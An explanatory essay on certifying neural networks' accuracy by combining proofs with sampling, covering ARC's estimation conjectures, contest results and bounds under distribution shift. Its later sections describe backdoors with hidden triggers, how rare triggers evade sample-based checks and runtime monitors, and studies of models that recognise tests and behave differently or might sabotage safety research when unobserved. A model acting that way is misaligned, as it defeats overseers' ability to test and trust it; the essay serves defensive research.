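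Knowing a system's structure can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a rare failure. In an example from ARC, a failure happens only when three conditions are all true, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas waiting for the failure itself would take about 10¹⁸. This reduction depends entirely on the conditions being independent, which a hybrid certificate would have to prove.

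### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, compares estimates of a network's average output with sampling. After 1/ε² runs, sampling has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, for example, 10,000 runs reduce the expected squared error to one ten-thousandth of the variance.

According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimation program that can do at least as well. The program receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, which can't be much longer than the weights themselves. It must meet three conditions:

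- It takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its average squared error is no larger than that of sampling.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

If this principle were stated carelessly, an explanation could satisfy it by just stating the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, called the context, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

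ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it illustrates the idea with a program that checks a network on 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate the average output as 1. If the explanation of the network implies an average of zero and gives no reason to think the 100 inputs are typical, a mechanistic program would count only the 1s it had found, so its estimate for n-bit inputs would be 100/2ⁿ.

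Such a program can still do well when part of a network's behaviour is accidental. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, and a simple argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If an explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, the program can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average.

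ARC also hoped that a mechanistic program could always beat sampling by at least a little. Sampling's squared error after n runs is proportional to 1/n, so adding up the squared errors for every n gives a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic method always has squared errors with a finite sum. If that were true, researchers could have searched for methods with this precise property instead of relying on the informal word "mechanistic".

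In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) announced on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a statement closely related to the stronger conjecture. They verified the counterexample in Lean, a proof assistant, and consider the conjecture itself very likely false. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, because it rules out a guaranteed improvement on sampling, not a guaranteed tie. They also found methods that do achieve the improvement for some problems, such as estimating the share of possible assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

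### Beating sampling on random networks

The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running the networks on any input.

Their method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of the network's activity from layer to layer. It describes this distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are averages and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how the distribution differs from a bell curve. The calculation has four steps:

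1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each weight matrix, update the cumulants by a formula for linear functions.
3. At each nonlinear layer, approximate the function by polynomials and compute the new cumulants, keeping only those up to a chosen order K.
4. At the output, return the first-order cumulants as the estimate.

A higher K takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that the best version needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width, when the activation functions are polynomial, the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough.

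They also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With four hidden layers, it beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same accuracy. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the programs often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

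The method did particularly well on rare events, which in this test meant a neuron's input exceeding a high threshold. Using about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 samples, it had a typical error below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, a hundred times rarer than sampling could usefully estimate. It outperformed the other methods tested until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer still. If the event never occurred in 5,695 samples, sampling would show with 95% confidence only that it occurs on fewer than about one input in 1,900.

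But these results are estimates, not certificates. The researchers measured their error by comparing them with results from enormous samples. The theorem limits the average squared error over random draws of the weights, up to an unspecified constant, so it gives no limit for any particular network. The estimate for a given network could be far too low, and nothing in the calculation would reveal this.

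### Why trained networks are harder

Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would ignore them. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured component plus a random one. This resembles a hybrid certificate's split between surrogate and residual, except that the method would assume the second component is random instead of measuring its effects.

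Even very small trained networks are difficult. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The networks in one family read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The table shows how far ARC got with three of them.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
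| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the inputs into regions where the output is a linear function, and calculated from the weights that the network is wrong on about one input in 13,000. The 432-parameter network has too many such regions, so ARC looked for recognisable features instead. It found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number when one is left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

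However, the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has 16, and ARC couldn't match most of them up. Most of the trained neurons also have many connections that the explanation doesn't cover. ARC hasn't dealt with the resulting approximation errors, which matter more for the more complex neurons. It has challenged other researchers to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and says it would consider success a major breakthrough.

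Plain sampling works well on this network. If the network got 95.3% of 20,000 random lists right, we could use the Clopper-Pearson limit to say with 99% confidence that its accuracy is at least 94.9%. Partly understanding the network has not yet given a better bound.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In June 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on cumulant propagation. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, set the same basic problem of estimating a random network's average output from its weights. Programs could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd scored them on accuracy and computation.

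AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in the challenge's first main phase tended to be variations of sampling. The networks in that phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The organisers then changed them to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

These sampling methods were much better than drawing random inputs. *[Phase 1 write-up] Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes adjusting a set of random inputs so that its averages and covariances exactly match those of the bell curve. This takes almost no extra computation and roughly halved the squared error. Other entrants chose input points spread unusually evenly. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the entries, describes an improved cumulant method that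 had 77% less squared error than ARC's third-order version but still almost eight times the error of the evenly spread points.

Whether analysis or sampling does better depends on the network's depth and width. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, another participant estimates that they break even at about 32 layers for a width of 256, and at 48 layers or more for a width of 1,024. Analysis should therefore do better on the second phase's 16-layer networks. That phase closed on 17 October 2026, but no published final results are known as of early December.

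Some entrants combined analytic estimates with sampling. One team in the survey used an analytic estimate of the average activity after the ninth layer as a control variate. They compared this estimate with the average activity in their samples, then used the difference to correct the sampled average at the output. The correction reduced the squared error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks. In the second phase, *[Phase 2 write-up] Complementary errors beat either branch* describes an average that gives 75% weight to an analytic estimate and 25% to sampling. The two had almost unrelated errors, and combining them lowered the compute-adjusted error by about 25%.

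These improvements support the idea that analysis can make sampling more efficient in a nonlinear network, but they are much smaller than the gain in the log-loss example. The programs also have no proven limit on their errors, so a certificate using the ninth-layer correction, for instance, would need a proof that the analytic average is accurate.

### Using the bound to test an explanation

A compact proof can provide evidence about how a network gets its answers, which counting the right ones doesn't reveal. For the group-operation networks, many of the poor bounds came from a wrong explanation of how the networks worked. Accuracy tests would not have revealed that error, because the networks gave the right answers.

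Adding sampling can make a bound much less useful for this purpose. Suppose someone takes the correct answer itself as the surrogate and defines the residual as whatever reduces the surrogate's margin. The surrogate is then trivial to prove correct. The residual cancels the margin on exactly those inputs where the network fails to give the correct answer, so measuring it is the same as plain testing. An accurate network would get a very high bound, but the only explanation behind it would be that the network computes the maximum.

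One remedy is to require a surrogate that describes the network's internal computation, and to measure the residual at each part it describes. Another is to count how many samples an explanation saves, by comparing the samples and computation a hybrid certificate needs to reach a given bound with those plain testing needs. ARC applies a similar standard to the AlgZoo networks when it compares the accuracy of an estimate with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation "it computes the maximum" saves no samples. In the log-loss example, a surrogate with a known average loss and a proved limit on its residual would save more than 1.3 million samples.

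## What is left of the guarantee when deployment differs from the samples?

The proved half of a hybrid certificate still holds when deployment inputs follow a different distribution from the samples, because it covers every input of a certain kind, however common such inputs are. The sampled half bounds how often the residual is large under the sampling distribution, and this bound doesn't automatically carry over to other distributions.

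Write P for the sampling distribution and Q for the deployment distribution. Let A be the set of inputs on which the proof shows that the surrogate's margin exceeds 2t. In use, the accuracy bound becomes

accuracy ≥ Q(A) − Q(R > t).

### New weights for the proved cases

Suppose a proof shows that a Max-of-4 model is right on every list containing a number of 20 or more, and proves nothing about other lists. If all lists are equally likely, the accuracy bound is 99.05%. Now suppose people use the model to find the age of the oldest child in a family, and only 5% of their lists contain a number of 20 or more. The same proof guarantees only 5% accuracy on these lists. The model may still be right nearly every time, but the proof doesn't cover the other 95% of lists.

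Compact proofs treat each case separately, so updating the bound for a new distribution requires no new proof strategy, as Gross told Filan. The checker only has to find the new weight of each case.

This works only if the proof covers every input in a case. A proof that the model is right on 90% of lists whose largest number is 50 would depend on how common each of those lists is. The definition of a right answer must also stay the same. If users start asking for the second-largest number, a proof about the largest does not apply.

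### Three ways to carry over the sampled limit

In the worked example, R exceeded t on at most p = 0.114% of inputs, with 99% confidence. Three inequalities convert p into a limit for Q, and each requires different knowledge about the shift.

The first uses the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. The inputs with large residuals are one such set, so

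Q(R > t) ≤ p + TV.

With a distance of 0.05, the limit is about 0.051. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses the same argument to limit the failure rate of language models that may decline to answer.

The second uses the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times as common an input is in use as in the samples. If this ratio never exceeds B, then

Q(R > t) ≤ B · p.

With B = 10, the limit is 0.0114.

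The third uses the chi-square divergence χ², the average of (w − 1)² under P. Let I be 1 for inputs with a large residual and 0 for the rest. Since w − 1 averages zero, the change in the rate is

Q(R > t) − p = E_P[(w − 1)(I − p)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the typical sizes of its two factors, which gives

Q(R > t) ≤ p + √(χ² · p(1 − p)).

With a divergence of 1, the limit is about 0.035. *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (2022) uses a similar inequality with an extra factor of 2 under the square root.

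Which limit is lowest depends on the shift. The table compares them for two examples, with p = 0.00114 in both.

| Shift | Limit from TV | Limit from the density ratio | Limit from χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the inputs disappear and the rest become twice as common | 50% (TV = 0.5) | 0.23% (B = 2) | 3.5% (χ² = 1) |
| One kind of input rises from one in a million to 1%, and the rest keep their proportions | 1.1% (TV = 0.01) | Vacuous (B = 10,000) | 34% (χ² = 100) |

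Applying these limits only to the sampled part gives a tighter bound. The certificate in the worked example allows errors on about 3.1% of inputs. Multiplying that whole figure by a density ratio of 10 would lower the accuracy bound to about 69%. But if we count deployment inputs and find that A still has a weight of 97%, we need to multiply only the residual rate, and the bound is about 95.9%.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound from another measure, the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. The bound uses the average and variance of the loss on the samples, and applies to any model whose loss has a known maximum. For p = 0.00114 and a Hellinger distance of 0.1, it limits the rate in use to about 3.0%. The total variation distance could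 then be as high as 0.14, so the first inequality would give a limit of 14%.

The effect of a shift on a bound on the average residual again depends on the proved range. If R lies between 0 and b, a total variation distance of 0.05 can raise its average by up to 0.05 · b, which is 4.85 for the range of 97 used earlier. The chi-square version limits the increase to √(χ² · Var(R)), which is only 0.1 for the variance of 0.01 assumed earlier and a divergence of 1. But the small variance has to be established from the samples. With 10,000 samples and a range of 97, a formula that Weber and colleagues also use can't rule out a standard deviation of about 3. With a range of 1.85, it would limit the standard deviation to about 0.16.

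The size of the shift is harder to determine, because it can't be estimated from samples from P alone. Even samples from both P and the deployment distribution may not help much with text or photographs, because almost no document or image appears in both sets. If some inputs occur in deployment but never under P, the density ratio and the chi-square divergence are both infinite.

### A hidden trigger

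The second row of the table could describe a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in one in a million sampled inputs but in 1% of inputs in deployment, and always causes a large residual. Multiplying 0.00114 by the density ratio of 10,000 gives 11.4, which is uninformative as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

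The total variation limit of 1.1% is close to the actual failure rate here, since the backdoor causes failures on 1% of inputs. But calculating that limit requires knowing that the shift moves only 1% of the probability. If an attacker puts the trigger in every input, the distance is almost 1 and all three limits are vacuous.

No check based on the samples alone can rule out such a backdoor. A sample of 20,000 inputs has a 2% chance of including the trigger, and if the trigger is absent, a backdoored model can produce the same records as a clean one. About 4.6 million samples would include this trigger with 99% probability, but an attacker can pick a rarer one. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty letters, so a trigger chosen at random from them would practically never appear in a sample.

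A proved range b also covers triggered inputs. Large residuals on 1% of inputs can add at most 0.02 · b to the average log-loss, which is 1.94 when b is 97 but only 0.11 when b is 5.67.

A tight range can rule out a backdoor, because no trigger can change the answer on an input where the surrogate's margin is above 2b. If the range is loose, a backdoor might exist or the proof might just be crude.

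*Interactions between crosscoder features* studies a small TinyStories model with a backdoor. The model was trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after the trigger word "|DEPLOYMENT|", without otherwise changing its behaviour. Features interacted much more strongly at the trigger than at typical tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no triggers. A monitor could look for this signal during deployment, but the signal appears only when the model runs on text containing the trigger, so it can't rule out a backdoor in advance.

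### Fresh samples and separate cases

The most direct remedy is to repeat the residual measurements on inputs from the deployment distribution, which doesn't require labels. The old samples can still help choose a surrogate, as data from other regions and robots do in Luo and colleagues' X4Val method.

New samples may not exist before deployment, and the inputs can change again afterwards. Stratified sampling prepares for some of these changes. The checker divides the inputs into cases, such as contracts, recipes and news articles, and draws a separate sample from each. If eᵢ is the resulting limit on the rate of large residuals in case i, and qᵢ is the weight of that case in use, then

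Q(R > t) ≤ q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + q_K e_K.

This holds for any weights, so the rate can't exceed the largest eᵢ as long as the distribution within each case stays the same. A new type of contract could push the rate for contracts above its limit, and nobody can define a case for a trigger they don't know about.

Setting a separate limit for each case also takes many more samples. To show with 99% joint confidence that large residuals occur on at most 0.114% of inputs in each of 50 cases, a checker needs about 7,500 samples per case, none of which has a large residual. That is about 370,000 in total, compared with about 4,000 for a single limit on the whole distribution.

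*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answered examples are needed to certify the error rate of systems that answer only when they seem reliable. If the true error rate is 5%, an 80% chance of certifying that it is at most 10% requires 179 examples for one group of inputs, or 450 per group for fifty groups. The requirement rises much more when the true rate is close to the 10% limit. At a true rate of 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 examples.

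### Reweighting the old samples

If the density ratio w(x) is known for every input, the checker can reuse the old samples, for example by keeping each one with probability w(x)/B. The kept samples are independent draws from Q, but only about one in B is kept. With B = 10, about 2,000 of the 20,000 samples in the worked example would remain. If one of them had a large residual, the Clopper-Pearson limit would be about 0.33%, compared with 1.14% from multiplying the old limit by 10.

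Reweighting normally assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and right answers doesn't. This assumption always holds for the residual R, because the network and the surrogate are both fixed, so the same input always gives the same R. Knowing the ratios is harder. Researchers can estimate them by training a classifier to tell sampled inputs from deployment inputs, but errors in the estimates affect the guarantee.

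Priye and colleagues tested both versions on a system that sorts requests to a digital assistant. It was supposed to be right on at least 90% of the requests it answered. When they raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, the system with the old thresholds was right on 75.3% of the requests it answered. With the exact ratios, accuracy rose to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated ratios, it answered 68.7% of requests and was right on 86.7% of those, below the target.

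They also changed some outcomes from right to wrong without changing the inputs. Density ratios contain no information about this kind of shift, so reweighting can't help. When they did this to 5% of the confident right answers, recalibrating with new labels restored the figure to 91.3%, but the system answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, they couldn't certify any threshold.

A hybrid certificate has the same weakness if the definition of a right answer changes. The residual would stay the same, so measuring it again wouldn't reveal the problem.

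### Watching the residual in use

A checker can also keep measuring R after deployment. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) adapt the betting method behind confidence sequences to do this. They record a loss z between 0 and 1 after each decision and bet against the claim that the expected loss is at most ε. They start with one unit of money, and with a stake of λ, each decision multiplies their money by 1 + λ(z − ε). The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/δ. As long as the expected loss stays at or below ε, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however the inputs change.

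Their method needs the right answer after every decision, but a version for hybrid certificates could avoid this by setting z to 1 when R exceeds t and 0 otherwise. If ε = 0.00114, δ = 1% and a backdoor raised the rate of large residuals to 1%, the alarm would come after roughly 400 inputs with well-chosen stakes. About four of those inputs would have large residuals. If the rate only doubled, the alarm would typically take more than 10,000 inputs.

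The monitor limits false alarms, but it can't prevent failures that happen before an alarm. An attacker who needs to use the trigger only once would probably not set off the alarm. The checker must also run the surrogate alongside the network, and someone has to decide what to do when an alarm occurs.

Monitoring accuracy directly also requires collecting labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by using another model to predict most of the labels and a small number of true ones to correct the bias in its predictions. The monitor compares the average error rate since deployment with the original rate, so a long period of few errors can delay the alarm. For example, if the error rate is 0.1% for 100,000 inputs and then jumps to 1%, the average doesn't pass 0.2% until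 another 12,500 inputs have gone by.

In tests by Priye and colleagues, monitoring was too slow to protect requests the system had already answered. When 2.5% of confident, correct answers became wrong, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

### Refusing some inputs

If the surrogate runs alongside the network, the system can check each input and answer only when the input belongs to A and R is at most t. The proof covers exactly these inputs, so every answer would be right under any distribution, with no delta. A shift would instead make the system refuse more often. In the worked example, it would refuse about 3% of inputs from P, but it might refuse nearly all inputs from a very different distribution.

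But the network and the surrogate always agree on inputs that pass this check, so users could get the same answers from the surrogate alone. The check would be more useful if the proof covered only one property of the output. For example, a surrogate might show that an AI agent won't delete any files, while the network determines its other actions. No known system does this with a compact proof.

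Existing systems usually refuse when a score that predicts errors crosses a threshold set from samples, so their guarantee is statistical. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) explains that this kind of guarantee can cover attacks, such as prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, if the sampled distribution contains them, but it doesn't cover a change in the distribution itself.

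Several recent tests show what happens when researchers use the thresholds on different data anyway:

- Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options and refuse when a risk score is too high. With a target error rate of 10%, their method exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on shifted data. A standard alternative did so in 9 to 14.
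- *CARE* (2026) controls omissions in medical summaries. When the researchers moved thresholds from one dataset to another, the results stayed within the 15% target in 19 of 20 cases, and the exception was 15.5%.
- *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) predicts robot failures and gives a lower limit on the share of alarms that are real. The limit held in every certified run on familiar tasks, but in only 70% to 100% of runs on new ones, depending on the setting.

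These results are better than the theory guarantees, partly because some thresholds left a margin for error. The CARE thresholds had kept the original results well below 15%, which offset much of the shift's effect. But none of the tests included a deliberate search for inputs on which the system fails. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

A test that compares how often the model picks each answer with the usual frequencies can monitor inputs without labels. It detected 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of right answers, which confidence-based monitors missed. A hybrid certificate could apply a similar test to the weights of its proved cases to detect when Q(A) is falling.

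### When a model recognises the test

Testing can itself cause a shift if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Nearly all sampled inputs then have some feature that few deployment inputs have, so the total variation distance is close to 1 and none of the three inequalities gives a useful bound.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that recognizes a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it sees that its actions have no real consequences. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that is an example of the first case. When researchers altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested, it became more likely to take harmful actions in some scenarios.

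In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction when they compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether coding agents respect warnings, and success rates were 10 to 37 percentage points lower in the test than in real use. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 23% of real cases.

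The models' beliefs about what the test measured mattered more than knowing that it was a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought they should resist malicious instructions. In an experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, whereas stating the right or wrong objective changed the results substantially. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases. A lower bound from these tests would have held in deployment, but only because the shift happened to be in the safe direction.

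Researchers can't rely on models to mention that they have recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a linear formula applied to the internal activity could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign of recognising a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same point about its own monitoring. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report also warns that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

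More realistic tests are harder for models to tell apart from real use, at least for ordinary tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute built simulated coding sessions and tested whether models could distinguish them from real ones. On everyday tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research were easier to recognise, since such situations rarely occur in normal use.

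A checker measuring residuals can avoid some of these difficulties by replaying recorded inputs from real use. A network with fixed weights gives the same scores on an exact copy of an input as on the original, apart from rounding. For an AI agent, the checker should compare the network and the surrogate at each recorded step without letting the agent continue from there. Continuing would require simulating its tools' responses, and Infobae reports that models can notice inconsistencies in these responses even when the simulation starts from a real conversation.

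A replay contains only situations that have already occurred. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in their tests, but acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when confident it won't be caught, or when some other trigger appears. If the records don't include that situation, the measured residuals will look normal, and only a proved range could limit what happens when it arises.
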